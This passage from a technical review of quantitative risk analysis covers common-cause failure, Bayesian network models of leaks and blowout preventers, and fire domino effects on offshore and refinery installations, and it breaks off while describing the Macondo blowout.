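These figures depend a good deal on judgement, as the record for level transmitters shows. Of 54 failures, 13 occurred in three common-cause events, which involved nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives 24%. Counting each event as a double failure gives 6/47, or 13%. A third formula gives the probability that a second transmitter in a group fails when one has failed. It requires the group size, which the records did not include. Hauge and colleagues assumed groups of nine, the size of the largest event, and got 18%. With groups of 20, the same formula gives 7%, close to the old handbook value.

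The reviewers also counted failures of similar valves in different parts of an installation, even where neither valve backed up the other, so the plain share is probably too high for a redundant pair. They considered the estimates for fire dampers too high and suggested 20%, well below all of them.

Sites differ even more, with the estimated beta factor for shutdown valves ranging from 5% on one installation to 40% on another. Three problems account for 40 of the 68 shared valve failures: badly designed hydraulic connections (19 valves), the wrong type of valve (11), and a faulty gasket and spring (10). An installation without these problems would have a much lower beta factor than the average.

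SINTEF publishes its reliability figures in a handbook for the PDS method (a Norwegian acronym for the reliability of such systems). The method keeps the beta factor for pairs and adds correction factors for larger groups, to allow for shared causes that disable only some of the copies. The latest edition, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), draws on data from 54 facilities overall. It cites the same review of 12,000 notifications for its beta factors, but gives 8% for shutdown valves rather than 12%.

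The choice matters in practice. The handbook's failure rate for these valves is 2.3 per million hours. For two valves in series with yearly tests, the formula gives:

| Beta factor | Source of the value | Probability that neither valve closes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2013 handbook, and the best installation in the review | 1 in 1,600 |
| 8% | 2021 handbook | 1 in 1,090 |
| 12% | 2015 suggestion | 1 in 760 |
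| 40% | Worst installation in the review | 1 in 245 |

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into levels, and level 3 requires a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. The same pair of valves meets that limit with two of these beta factors and misses it with the other two, even before counting the sensors and the logic unit. At the worst installation, two valves are only about two and a half times more reliable than one.

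### Miscalibration as a node

A Bayesian network could include miscalibration as a node. Suppose that a technician miscalibrates a pair of pressure sensors with a probability of 0.02. Each sensor fails with a probability of 0.5 if the calibration is wrong and 0.05 if it is right. The overall failure probability of one sensor is

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.059

and the probability that both fail is

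0.02 × 0.5² + 0.98 × 0.05² = 0.00745

An analyst who treated the sensors as independent would get 0.059², or about 0.0035, less than half the correct figure. Arrows from the calibration node to both sensors also let evidence about one sensor change the estimate for the other:

| What the engineer knows | Probability of miscalibration | Probability that sensor B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.02 | 0.059 |
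| Sensor A has failed | 0.169 | 0.126 |
| Sensor A has failed, and its calibration was right | 0 | 0.05 |
| Sensor A has failed, and its calibration was wrong | 1 | 0.5 |

A beta factor of about 0.076 would reproduce both the joint probability of 0.00745 and the rise from 0.059 to 0.126, so for two sensors the network has no numerical advantage until somebody checks the calibration. A fixed beta factor cannot represent the result of that check because it does not separate miscalibration from other shared causes. It also does not show what better training would achieve. If training halved the probability of miscalibration, the network would give a joint failure probability of 0.0050, while an analyst using a beta factor would have to guess the new value.

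The two methods also give different probabilities that all sensors fail when a third is added. The network gives 0.0026, because a miscalibrated sensor still works half the time. The ordinary beta-factor model, with the same beta of 0.076, gives 0.0046. The PDS method uses correction factors to reduce this kind of error.

Miscalibration is a problem offshore. Hauge and colleagues found that one faulty test procedure had miscalibrated at least one gas detector and possibly about ten more. They also report that special training at one facility seemed to have reduced calibration errors.

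A node can also link different components, whereas a beta factor normally applies to copies of the same one. *Algorithms for Bayesian network modeling and reliability inference of complex multistate systems* (2022) models two different parts of a satellite antenna with a shared cause of failure, which has a probability of 0.108. When the cause is present, the parts' failure probabilities rise from 0.019 to 0.187 and from 0.013 to 0.143. These inputs give a probability of 0.0031 that both parts fail. Multiplying the parts' overall failure probabilities, as if they failed independently, gives 0.0010, about a third of the correct figure.

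The network needs the probability of the cause and the failure probability of each component with and without it. Ordinary failure records reveal little about these. Lowering a miscalibrated sensor's failure probability from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the joint failure probability from 0.00745 to 0.0033, while raising it to 0.9 increases the joint probability to 0.0187. Across that range, the failure rate of a single sensor, which is what a plant usually records, only moves between 0.053 and 0.067. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) describes the same problem in common-cause models generally, where analysts usually have plenty of information about a component's total failure rate but very little about how many components fail together.

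Maintenance records often omit the cause of a failure. In the Norwegian review, seven of the eleven common-cause events among pressure safety valves had no information about why the valves failed. Most smoke detector notifications recorded only that somebody had replaced the detector. An analyst can count such events towards a beta factor but cannot assign them to a node.

### Networks for blowout preventers

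A subsea blowout preventer has redundancy at several levels. On a command from the rig, hydraulic rams close and seal the well. Two control pods, one blue and one yellow, can each operate the rams. In the control sequence described in *Our recent research* (Cai, 2016), the controller opens a pilot valve in the blue pod, then checks whether the valve has moved within 10 seconds and whether the ram has closed within 20. If either check fails, the controller switches to the yellow pod and repeats the steps. If that also fails, it raises an alarm. The second pod protects against a fault in the first, but not against a jammed ram.

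Baoping Cai and co-workers at China University of Petroleum have built a series of Bayesian networks for this equipment. *Using Bayesian networks in reliability evaluation for subsea blowout preventer control system* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2012) compares two designs for the control system. Triple modular redundancy has three copies of the control equipment and follows the majority, while double dual modular redundancy has two pairs. The networks allow for common-cause failure and "imperfect coverage", the possibility that a redundant system does not detect a faulty unit and recover from it. If that happens, one fault can disable the whole system even though the spare units still work.

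The double dual system was slightly more reliable in the analysis. Cai and colleagues also compared each component's failure probability before and after assuming that the whole system had failed, as in the propane example. They concluded that the triple system would gain most from better Ethernet switches, programmable logic controllers and computers, and the double dual system from better switches and computers. These rankings are probably more useful than the comparison between the designs, because a slight difference in reliability could easily reverse under other assumptions about shared failures.

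Good data on those assumptions are hard to find for control equipment. Hauge and colleagues left logic units out of their beta estimates because the facilities did not label the parts separately and had recorded too few failures. For similar reasons, Ottermo and colleagues relied heavily on expert judgement for control logic. Better data exist for the mechanical parts of blowout preventers. Between 1983 and 2019, SINTEF and the company Exprosoft reviewed preventer reliability on nearly 1,000 wells. One of those studies, *Reliability of Deepwater Subsea BOP, Phase II DW*, took its failure data mainly from the daily drilling reports of 26 rigs.

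*Dynamic Bayesian network modeling of reliability of subsea blowout preventer stack*, a later paper by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2015), models the stack of preventers rather than its controls. It represents common causes as shocks that can disable several components at once, and tests how the results change with the failure rates and the coverage. A shock is more flexible than a beta factor because it need not disable every component. But the network still gives the shock a rate without specifying a physical cause, so an engineer who learns from it that a shock has probably occurred does not know whether to look for corrosion, a bad repair or contaminated hydraulic fluid.

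Researchers also study redundancy in this equipment with methods other than Bayesian networks. *Availability analysis of subsea blowout preventer using Markov model considering demand rate* combines the PDS beta factor with a Markov model, which tracks how a system moves between working and failed states. It found that availability was similar with three pipe rams and with four. Shared failures would produce that pattern, since they limit how much each extra ram can improve availability. *Reliability analysis of dynamic reliability block diagram* (2019) adds a common-cause block to a more traditional diagram and converts the result into another kind of causal graph, partly to reduce the number of parameters. Its example is also a blowout preventer control system.

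### Nuclear records of shared causes

Nuclear operators have the largest collection of data on common-cause failures. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database to which nine countries now contribute. It contains 2,197 events from about 209,000 "group years", or roughly one event per group per century, where a group is a set of similar components with the same function in one plant. All the components in the group failed in 173 of the events, or about once in 1,200 group years.

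In the database, human actions in design or operation cause more of the complete failures than manufacturing defects do. The analysts also examined 142 events with signs of a poor safety culture and found that staff actions and inadequate procedures caused about 77% of them. Often the same people had applied the same procedure to every copy of a component, so the analysts suggest using different staff for testing and maintenance. An analyst could represent the shared procedure as a node in a Bayesian network, then remove its arrow to one of the components to estimate the effect of using separate crews.

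The data are harder to convert into probabilities. In about 80% of the events no more than one component had failed completely and the others were only degraded, so analysts have to decide how much of a failure each degraded component represents. They also have to discard plants and events that do not resemble the system under study. In trial calculations for emergency diesel generators and centrifugal pumps, Chatri and colleagues obtained estimates similar to published ones, but some of the data sets mixed groups with significantly different failure behaviour.

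The database has little data on newer equipment, with only ten events for digital control systems. It also has only nine events in which one cause affected different types of component. These events can disable several safety functions at once, and a beta factor for a single component type leaves them out. A Bayesian network can include them, but with so few events, its probabilities would be based mostly on judgement.

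Engineers can combine the two methods by giving known shared causes their own nodes and using a beta factor for the rest. Hauge and colleagues recommend something close to this for the hydraulic unit that slowed the shutdown valves, which they say analysts should ideally model as a separate source of failure. Analysts who combine the methods have to avoid counting the same failures twice. Of the 73 blowdown-valve failures in the Norwegian review, 17 were in common-cause events, and ten of those came from a single leak in the air supply. If the air supply gets its own node, those ten failures belong there, and the shared fraction falls from 23% of all 73 failures to 11% of the remaining 63.

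## Gas leaks on Norwegian offshore platforms: barriers, people and organisation

Oil and gas leaks are the most critical precursors of major accidents on petroleum facilities, according to *Maintenance of petroleum process plant systems as a source of major accidents?* (2016). *On the analysis of hydrocarbon leaks in the Norwegian offshore industry* (Vinnem, 2010) examined about 175 leaks from 2001 to 2010, or 17 to 18 a year. Many leaks start with maintenance. For example, a technician may forget to close a valve after an inspection, or a mechanic may fit a flange (a bolted pipe joint) badly, and gas escapes when production restarts.

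Standard risk analyses barely cover such errors. They began as a tool for designers, who do not yet know who will work on the platform or how. *Activity based risk analysis for process plant operations* explains that analysts therefore typically assume that operations will match some industry average. PLOFAM, a model for estimating leak frequencies, bases its estimates on the number of pieces of equipment of each type, which was the best single predictor. Offshore Norge's report on the model acknowledges that this leaves out many influences, and that past leak frequencies vary significantly between installations. Norwegian and British rules require risk analyses to include human and organisational factors. *Quantitative risk analysis offshore* (Skogdalen and Vinnem, 2011) studied 15 analyses and found that they included these factors only to some extent, with large differences between them.

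Norwegian researchers have tried to make risk analyses reflect the crew actually on board rather than an average crew. Their methods add risk-influencing factors, which are conditions, such as competence or time pressure, that make failures more or less likely but are not failures themselves.

### BORA and the forgotten valve

Barrier and operational risk analysis (BORA) keeps the event tree and the fault trees. It adds a single layer of factors beneath each basic event, with an arrow from each factor to the event. This looks like a small Bayesian network, but it has no conditional probability tables, and the analyst treats each factor's state as known.

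The analyst grades each factor from A (the best practice in the industry) through C (average) to F (the worst), and gives it a weight. The basic event's probability then becomes

P(revised) = P(average) × (w₁Q₁ + … + wₙQₙ)

The weights add up to one. Q is 1 for a factor graded C. For an F, it is the highest plausible probability of the event divided by the average, and for an A, it is the lowest divided by the average. Q for the other grades comes from linear interpolation between these values.

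In *Barrier and operational risk analysis of hydrocarbon releases (BORA-Release) Part II*, Sklet, Vinnem and Aven (2006) tried the method on a Norwegian production platform. They chose three scenarios that were important according to leak statistics: a valve left in the wrong position, a badly fitted flange, and internal corrosion. For the first two, platform staff and company safety specialists agreed on the weights in workshops. The grades came from a questionnaire survey across the Norwegian shelf, and most of the human error probabilities came from a handbook written mainly for nuclear power plants.

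In the valve scenario, the crew carries out 28 inspections a year, and an average technician leaves a valve in the wrong position after 3 in 1,000. The technician then checks the work. This check fails if the technician skips it (0.01) or does it without noticing the valve (0.33), which gives a combined probability of 0.337. Nobody else checks, so the leak frequency for an average crew is

28 × 0.003 × 0.337 = 0.028 a year

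This platform scored D for time pressure, work practice and the human-machine interface, and C for everything else. The plausible range for the technician's first error was 0.001 to 0.009, so Q is 3 for an F and 1.67 for a D. Time pressure and the interface carry 12 of the 28 weight points for that error, and the multiplier is

(12/28) × 1.67 + (16/28) × 1 = 1.29

The same calculation gives multipliers of 1.51 for skipping the check and 1.13 for overlooking the valve. With all three, the leak frequency rises by 46%, to 0.041 a year. If only the grade for time pressure changes, the case study's inputs give these results:

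| Grade for time pressure | Leaks per year | One leak in about |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.017 | 57 years |
| C | 0.030 | 33 years |
| D (the platform's grade) | 0.041 | 24 years |
| F | 0.068 | 15 years |

A badly fitted flange leads to a leak only if three barriers fail: the mechanic's own check, a check by somebody else, and a leak test. The platform's grades raised the frequency of bad fittings by 27% and the failure probabilities of the three barriers by 10%, 36% and 66%. Multiplied together, these increases tripled the leak frequency, from 0.0012 to 0.0038 a year. Even so, flanges accounted for less than a tenth as many leaks as valves.

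Sklet and colleagues then tested possible improvements for the valve and flange scenarios combined. Reducing time pressure from D to C cut the leak frequency by 28%, while better communication cut it by only 2%. Having a second person check the valves cut it by 68%, slightly more than the 61% from raising every factor by one grade.

They did not grade the factors for corrosion, which accounted for 0.043 leaks a year, about as many as the valves. Better inspection of "dead legs", the pipe sections without flow, cut corrosion leaks the most, by 52%.

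### Hybrid causal logic

BORA adjusts each basic event separately, even when the same factor affects several of them. This does no harm as long as the analyst knows the factor's state. If the state is uncertain, the barriers are no longer independent, because a rushed crew is likely to do all its checks badly.

Røed, Mosleh and colleagues (2009), in *On the use of the hybrid causal logic method in offshore risk analysis*, proposed a remedy first developed for aviation. Event trees and fault trees still represent the sequence of failures, and a Bayesian network beneath them represents the human and organisational factors. Each factor appears only once, with arrows to every basic event it affects. Factors can also influence one another, so management's attention to safety can affect the maintenance crew's.

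The flange scenario shows how much the sharing can matter. Suppose time pressure is equally likely to be at its best (A) or its worst (F). With BORA's inputs, the leak frequency is 0.0013 a year in the first case and 0.0094 in the second, an average of 0.0053. An analyst who averages each failure's probability over the two cases before multiplying gets 0.0040, a quarter too low.

Analysts can make this mistake by calculating the network in one program and copying its results into a fault tree program. Røed and colleagues allow this as an approximation, but an exact answer needs an algorithm that handles the trees and the network together.

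Their network also needs many more numbers than BORA. For example, one factor, the execution of the leak test, has four parents. With six states for each factor, its conditional probability table has 7,776 entries. Røed and colleagues use a fixed rule to calculate these entries from a few judgements. They admit that the method is resource-intensive and partly mechanical.

### Risk OMT and the influence of management

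BORA covers the people doing the work but not management's strategic decisions. Risk OMT (organisational, human and technical factors) adds a second layer for those decisions. Vinnem, Bye and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *Risk modelling of maintenance work on major process equipment*, and Gran, Bye and colleagues (2012) assessed it in *Evaluation of the Risk OMT model for maintenance work*.

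Vatn (2011), in *Risk_OMT*, sets out the mathematics. One version turns everything, including the fault trees and event trees, into a Bayesian network. A hybrid version uses a network only for the factors and evaluates the trees in the usual way. There are separate networks for mistakes (acting on a wrong judgement), slips and lapses (such as forgetting a step), and deliberate violations. Each factor close to the work has one parent at management level, such as the management of tasks for time pressure.

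Risk OMT also treats a grade as evidence about a factor rather than as its true state, since a questionnaire can be wrong. Vatn puts the grades on a scale from 0 to 1, with C at 0.42, D at 0.58 and E at 0.75. The state of the management factor determines the prior for time pressure, a beta distribution, and the crew's grade updates it.

Suppose the survey gives time pressure a D. If the management of tasks is average (C), the estimate for time pressure is 0.50, about halfway between C and D. If the management of tasks is considerably worse than average (E), it is 0.65. These figures assume a medium-strength link between the two levels and a standard deviation of 0.1 for errors in the grade. With BORA's other inputs for the valve scenario, the leak frequency is then about 0.035 a year under average management and 0.044 under poor management, an increase of a quarter with the same survey answers.

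Risk OMT also has a beta factor for human checks, to account for a checker repeating the error of the person who did the job. The factor is nine times as high when the same crew does the job and the check as when different crews do. For a lapse such as a forgotten valve, with average stress and complexity, it is 0.045 for the same crew and 0.005 for different crews. In the valve scenario, shared errors would add about 0.004 leaks a year with the same crew and 0.0004 with different crews.

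### Judgements that spread through the result

Keeping the trees and putting networks only beneath them has two advantages. Engineers can go on using familiar diagrams, as with Tolo and Andrews's extended fault trees, and analysts can easily see what the factors contribute. If an analyst sets every factor in BORA to C, the valve scenario returns to 0.028 leaks a year, so the remaining 0.013 comes from the grades and weights.

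But those grades and weights affect almost every basic event, and they rest largely on judgement. Time pressure had such a large effect in the case study partly because the workshops had given it the maximum weight for several errors. The plausible range set for each probability matters as much. By default, BORA lets a factor raise or lower a probability tenfold, which makes Q equal to 4 for a grade of D. If the analysts had used this default for the two rarer errors in the valve scenario, the same grades and weights would have given 0.076 leaks a year instead of 0.041.

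More elaborate ways of collecting judgements do not remove the problem. In *Quantitative risk modelling of maintenance work on major offshore process equipment*, Zhen, Vinnem and colleagues reworked the valve scenario with fuzzy scores instead of exact values. They weighted five experts by position, education, length of service and age. A senior academic received 28% of the weight and a worker with 30 years' service received 13%, although the worker may well have known more about how technicians handle valves.

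Zhen and colleagues estimated 0.045 leaks a year, close to BORA's 0.041. This agreement is weak evidence for either figure because they took the information behind their scores and weights from the BORA project. They also suggest that more detailed models are generally more credible, which is doubtful when each added detail requires another judgement.

Data could replace some of the judgements. Vatn proposes treating each maintenance job as a trial, recording whether an error occurred, and using regression to estimate how strongly each factor affects the error rate. A company would need many such records from periods with different grades. Even then, it could not separate errors in the grades from real variation in the factors, so Vatn assumes that the variance of the grading errors is a quarter of the variance of the factors.

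Halim, whose work on near misses in US waters is discussed above, used investigation reports to measure how contributing factors interact, then mapped the factors onto a Bayesian network for an offshore unit with safety instruments. The network estimates the cumulative risk when several barriers are impaired, and gives probability distributions for barrier failures and the incidents that follow. Investigation reports are closer to real events than weights set in a workshop, but they mostly describe work that went wrong. If time pressure appears in half of them, an analyst still needs to know how common it is in jobs that end safely to judge whether it raises the risk.

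Some conclusions depend much less on the factors than others. The second check on the valves reduced leaks by 68% with the platform's grades and by 77% with industry averages, so an operator could justify it without trusting the grades. The size of the benefit still depends on how often the second person would skip the check or miss the error. The 28% gain from reducing time pressure comes entirely from the grade, weights and ranges the analysts chose.

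### Comparison with recorded leaks

The BORA frequencies are predictions for one platform and are as hard to test as forecasts of blowouts. The chance of ten years without a valve leak is 66% if the true frequency is 0.041 a year and 76% if it is 0.028. Over 1,000 platform-years, the difference would be large enough to notice, with 41 expected leaks against 28, but the analysts would have to grade the factors in the same way on many platforms.

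In *Measures against hydrocarbon leaks*, Dahl, Kilskar and colleagues (2017) reviewed the literature on behalf of the oil company Statoil, which wanted to know which measures against leaks worked. They found no method that evaluated measures by their observed effect on leaks, which they attributed to leaks being rare. They found only two methods that modelled the effect of such measures, BORA and Risk OMT. They warned that Risk OMT needs large amounts of data and expert judgement, and that its results are predicted rather than observed.

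Leak records from the whole Norwegian sector can show whether a model includes the right causes, but they cannot confirm that time pressure should have a weight of 10 rather than 5. *Quantitative risk modelling in the offshore petroleum industry* (2019) reviews BORA, Risk OMT and related models, and uses a substantial set of Norwegian leaks to identify their weaknesses.

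## Fire and explosion spreading between storage tanks

When leaking gas or liquid ignites, the fire can damage neighbouring equipment and cause new fires or explosions there, which is called a domino effect. *How to address model uncertainty in the escalation of domino effects?* (Khakzad, Amyotte and colleagues, 2018) gives as examples the gas explosions at a Mexican tank farm in 1984 and the fires at the Hertfordshire Oil Storage Terminal in Britain in 2005.

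### From heat to damage

An accident can spread through heat radiation, blast pressure or flying fragments, which engineers call escalation vectors. An analyst first compares the heat or blast reaching each vessel with a threshold. *Threshold-Based Approach* (Cozzani, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2013) describes thresholds as conservative values below which the spread of an accident is not credible. For atmospheric tanks, which store liquids at about normal air pressure, the usual heat threshold is 15 kilowatts per square metre (kW/m²), roughly 15 times strong sunlight. The threshold for pressurised vessels is less settled. Three papers that Khakzad wrote or co-wrote in 2018 use 40, 45 and 50 kW/m².

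Above the threshold, the analyst estimates the probability of damage with a probit formula:

Y = a + b × ln(D)

P(damage) = Φ(Y − 5)

D is the blast pressure or, for heat, the time the vessel would take to fail. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the probability is 50% when Y is 5 and about 2% when Y is 3. The constants a and b come from experiments and accident data. For an atmospheric tank of volume V (in cubic metres) exposed to heat radiation Q, Naderpour and Khakzad (2018), in *Texas LPG Fire*, use

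ln(time to failure) = 9.9 − 1.13 × ln(Q) − 0.0000267 × V

Y = 12.54 − 1.847 × ln(time to failure)

with time in seconds. A small tank receiving 19.3 kW/m² would fail in just under 12 minutes, yet the formula puts its probability of damage at about 3 in a million. This is hard to believe, since tank fires can burn for hours or days. With the time in minutes, the second formula gives a probability above 0.99. Anyone using these formulas should therefore check the units against the original experiments.

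### Building the network

Khakzad, Khan, Amyotte and Cozzani published a method for modelling domino effects with a Bayesian network in 2013, and Khakzad Rostami's thesis includes a version of it. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Give each unit a node, and choose a first unit that is reasonably likely to have an accident and holds enough material to threaten the others.
2. Calculate the heat or blast reaching the other units, and keep those above the threshold.
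3. Estimate their damage probabilities. The unit with the highest probability comes next in the chain and gets an arrow from the first. Units with equal probabilities join the chain together.
4. Repeat the calculation from the newly damaged units, adding their heat to that of the fires already burning. A unit that was below the threshold may now be above it.
5. Add a node for each level of the domino effect. The first level requires damage to the first unit and at least one unit in the next group. Each further level requires the previous level and damage to at least one unit in the following group.

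Suppose that tank 1 is burning and that tank 2 ignites with a probability of 0.1. Tank 3 ignites with a probability of 0.05 if only tank 1 is burning, and 0.3 if both are. The overall probability that tank 3 ignites is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.075

An analyst who ignored the combined heat would use 0.05, which is a third too low. The error is larger for the worst outcome, in which all three tanks burn. Its probability is 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03, six times the 0.005 the analyst would get. The network can also help firefighters who have incomplete information. If they can see that tank 3 is burning but smoke hides tank 2, the probability that tank 2 is burning rises from 0.1 to 0.03/0.075, or 0.4.

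Heat from several fires adds up, but a blast wave lasts only seconds, so two blasts rarely coincide. When a unit faces separate threats, the method combines their probabilities with a "noisy-OR" rule, which treats each threat as an independent chance of damage:

P(damage) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

### Eight gasoline tanks

Khakzad Rostami applied the method to a tank farm adapted from an earlier study. The farm has eight tanks, each holding 2,000 tonnes of gasoline, in a three-by-three grid with one corner empty. Neighbouring tanks are 50 metres apart. Tank 1, in a corner, has a 0.00001 probability of a pool fire and a 0.000002 probability of a vapour cloud explosion. Any tank damaged later is equally likely to burn or explode.

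| Tank | Position relative to tank 1 | Probability of fire or explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 and 4 | Adjacent | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ each |
| 5 | Diagonal | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 and 7 | Two places along the same side | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ each |
| 6 and 8 | Farther away | 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ each |

The probability falls about a hundredfold at the first step of the spread, but only about tenfold at each later step. Khakzad Rostami concluded that safety measures should allow for several levels of spread.

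In this model, explosions cause nearly all the spread between tanks. An explosion in tank 1 has a 0.0685 probability of damaging an adjacent tank, compared with 5.4 in a million for a fire. If the heat formula should have used minutes, tanks 2 and 4 would be more than 70 times as likely to burn or explode as the table shows.

The blast results also depend on the pressure threshold. The pressure reaching the adjacent tanks is 10 kilopascals, above the thesis's threshold of 7. Khakzad and colleagues later gave a threshold of 22 kilopascals for atmospheric tanks, and with that value the explosion would not spread.

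### Fires that spread both ways

A fire in tank 2 can ignite tank 3, and vice versa. Arrows in both directions would create a loop, which a Bayesian network cannot contain, so the analyst has to decide in advance which tank comes first.

This choice affected the results for the tank farm. The first version of the network placed tank 5 after tanks 2 and 4. Given a fire in tank 6, the most probable sequence leading to it was an explosion in tank 1 and then one in tank 5, with tanks 2 and 4 unharmed. Because this contradicted the assumed order, Khakzad Rostami moved tank 5 into the same group as tanks 2 and 4. The most probable sequence then went through tank 2 instead of tank 5.

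Event trees have a similar problem because their results can depend on the order in which the analyst considers the tanks. *A Tutorial on Fire Domino Effect Modeling Using Bayesian Networks* (2021) describes a burning tank with two neighbours. If the analyst considers the first neighbour before the second, the probability that both ignite is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20. In the opposite order, it is 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18.

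One simple remedy is to build a separate network for each possible starting unit, but eight tanks then need eight networks, and more if several fires can start at once. The order in which each network places the remaining tanks may still be arbitrary. In another example from the tutorial, tanks 3 and 4 lie in mirror-image positions between two burning tanks, so they should be equally likely to ignite. With an arrow from tank 3 to tank 4, the probabilities are 0.63 for tank 3 and 0.74 for tank 4, and reversing the arrow swaps them.

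Analysts can also add duplicate nodes, so that a tank that escapes the first fire can ignite later from another fire. Khakzad and colleagues call this cumbersome and prone to error on larger sites. They prefer a dynamic Bayesian network, which *Application of dynamic Bayesian network to risk analysis of domino effects* (Khakzad, 2015) had already applied to this problem. In such a network, tanks 2 and 3 can each affect the other at the next time step without creating a loop.

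They compared the methods on four tanks in a rectangle, with tank 1 burning and tank 4 diagonally opposite it. For simplicity, they replaced the probit formula with P = 1 − 15/Q.

| Tank | Ordinary network | Network with duplicate nodes | Dynamic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Khakzad and colleagues concluded that the ordinary network underestimates the danger and can put the fires in the wrong order. But most of the increase for tank 2 arises because the duplicate nodes give tank 1 a second, independent chance to ignite it, again with a probability of 0.61, and not because fire spreads back from tank 4. Those two chances alone give a probability of 0.84. If tank 2 can ignite later only because of the extra heat from tank 4, its probability of catching fire is about 0.63, close to the original figure.

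Each added time step raises the probabilities further, and Khakzad and colleagues note that enough steps bring them close to one. In a six-tank example with two initial fires, the probability for tank 2 was 0.61 after two steps and 0.98 after four. They chose the number of steps by counting the tanks a fire must cross to reach the farthest one. It would be better to give each step a fixed length, such as five minutes, and use the probability of ignition within that time.

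Dynamic networks also need large conditional probability tables when a tank has many neighbours. The tutorial suggests the noisy-OR rule, which needs only one probability per neighbour. For a tank receiving 40 kW/m² from each of two fires, the rule gives a probability of 0.86, close to the 0.81 obtained by adding the heat from both fires. The rule fails when the heat from each fire is below the threshold but the total is above it. With 10 kW/m² from each fire, noisy-OR gives zero, while adding the heat gives 0.25.

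### Deciding which fire to fight

A dynamic network can include sprinklers and fire crews. *Which Fire to Extinguish First?* (Khakzad, 2018) models six gasoline tanks whose sprinklers fail to start one time in a hundred. A working sprinkler reduces the heat from a burning tank to 40% of its original level. Fire takes 5 to 20 minutes to spread to a neighbouring tank, so a crew may have time to intervene. Khakzad ranks the options using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one tank's state reduces uncertainty about another's.

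The tutorial adds decisions and losses to the network itself. In a row of five tanks, two are burning, and the crew can work on only two. Spraying foam on a burning tank cuts the heat it emits to 40% of its original level, while cooling an exposed tank cuts the heat it receives to 70%. If the crew does nothing, each burning tank ignites its intact neighbour with a probability of 0.63. Cooling both neighbours reduces this to 0.46, and fighting both fires reduces it to 0.06. The crew should fight the fires, but if the two percentages were swapped, cooling would be better. The percentages are assumptions, so a fire chief would need measurements from real fires before relying on the ranking.

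A dynamic network can also show which tanks to protect before any fire starts. In the five-tank example, the middle tank is the most likely to catch fire, and the tutorial suggests fireproofing the most vulnerable tanks or keeping them empty. *Application of Bayesian networks in fire domino effects modeling* similarly found that, because of their location, two of eight gasoline tanks had the greatest potential to spread a fire.

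### The refinery fire at Sunray, Texas

On February 16, 2007, propane leaked from a pipe at Valero's McKee refinery in Sunray and caught fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *LPG Fire at Valero* (2008) traces the leak to a section of pipe that had been out of use for about 15 years. Water had collected there and frozen, cracking the pipe, and the propane escaped when the ice melted. The fire burned for about 54 hours, injured four people and caused more than $50 million in direct losses.

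Naderpour and Khakzad built a Bayesian network of this accident. The leak was at the first of two propane-filled extraction towers, and the network runs from the freezing weather to the damage to equipment near the leak. They entered the frozen pipe and the failed safety barriers as evidence, then calculated what would happen next. It is the only model described here that can be compared with a real escalation.

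| Equipment | Calculated probability of damage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Second extraction tower | 0.98 | Survived |
| Pipe supports | 0.99 | Collapsed |
| Chlorine containers | 0.90 | Released about 2.5 tons of chlorine |
| Naphtha column | 0.64 | Damaged |
| Butane spheres | None expected, because the heat was below the threshold | Paint blistered on the nearest sphere |

Naderpour and Khakzad's results look good except for the second tower, but their formulas do not give the published figure of 0.98 for that tower. With its volume of 5.7 cubic metres and radiation of 49.9 kW/m², Y is 2.12, so Φ(Y − 5) is only about 0.002. The published figure matches Φ(Y), which suggests that they forgot to subtract 5. The same mistake would explain the 0.64 for the naphtha column. Correcting it would lower that probability to below 3 in a million, although the column really was damaged. If the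 formula should use minutes, both probabilities would instead be above 0.99.

The choice of threshold matters here too. Naderpour and Khakzad took their threshold of 40 kW/m² for pressurised vessels from *Escalation Thresholds in the Assessment of Domino Accidental Events* (Cozzani, Gubinelli and Salzano, 2006). The second tower would not have received an arrow under the 50 kW/m² threshold that Khakzad and colleagues used in the same year, because it would have been just below it.

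The network also leaves out part of how the fire spread. A jet of burning propane buckled a steel column that had no fireproofing. The pipe rack then collapsed, and burning liquids from the broken pipes spread to the naphtha column. The steel column was 77 feet from the jet fire, while industry standards required fireproofing only up to 50 feet, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Determines Massive Propane Fire at Valero Refinery in Sunray, Texas* (2008). In the network, the naphtha column is damaged only if the combined heat from both towers and the pipes exceeds the threshold. When Naderpour and Khakzad set the second tower to safe, the probability of damage to the naphtha column fell to zero.

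They estimated the expected damage from the accident at $36.4 million, of which $9.8 million was for the tower that survived. They also chose the equipment and the cause of the leak after reading the accident report, so even a close match would not have shown that the method could predict a fire.

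## Deepwater Horizon, Texas City and other accidents analysed afterwards

The Sunray network is one of several models that researchers have built around accidents that had already happened. Others cover the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 and the rupture of a heat exchanger at Geismar, Louisiana, in 2013. Official investigators described these accidents in detail, so a reader can compare each model with what happened and separate what people knew at the time from what was learned later.

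### The Macondo blowout

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig lost control of BP's Macondo well, about 50 miles off the coast of Louisiana. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and injured 17, and about five million barrels of oil escaped over 87 days. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Executive Summary* (2016), the crew was temporarily abandoning the well at the time, which means sealing it so that a production facility can later extract the oil and gas.

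A steel pipe called the casing lines a well, and cement fills the gap between the casing and the rock. At Macondo the crew used a light cement foamed with nitrogen. The Lloyd's Market Association (2025) says the nitrogen probably broke out of the cement, which let oil and gas into the gap. The oil and gas then entered the casing from below, past a cement plug and a one-way valve that had both failed.

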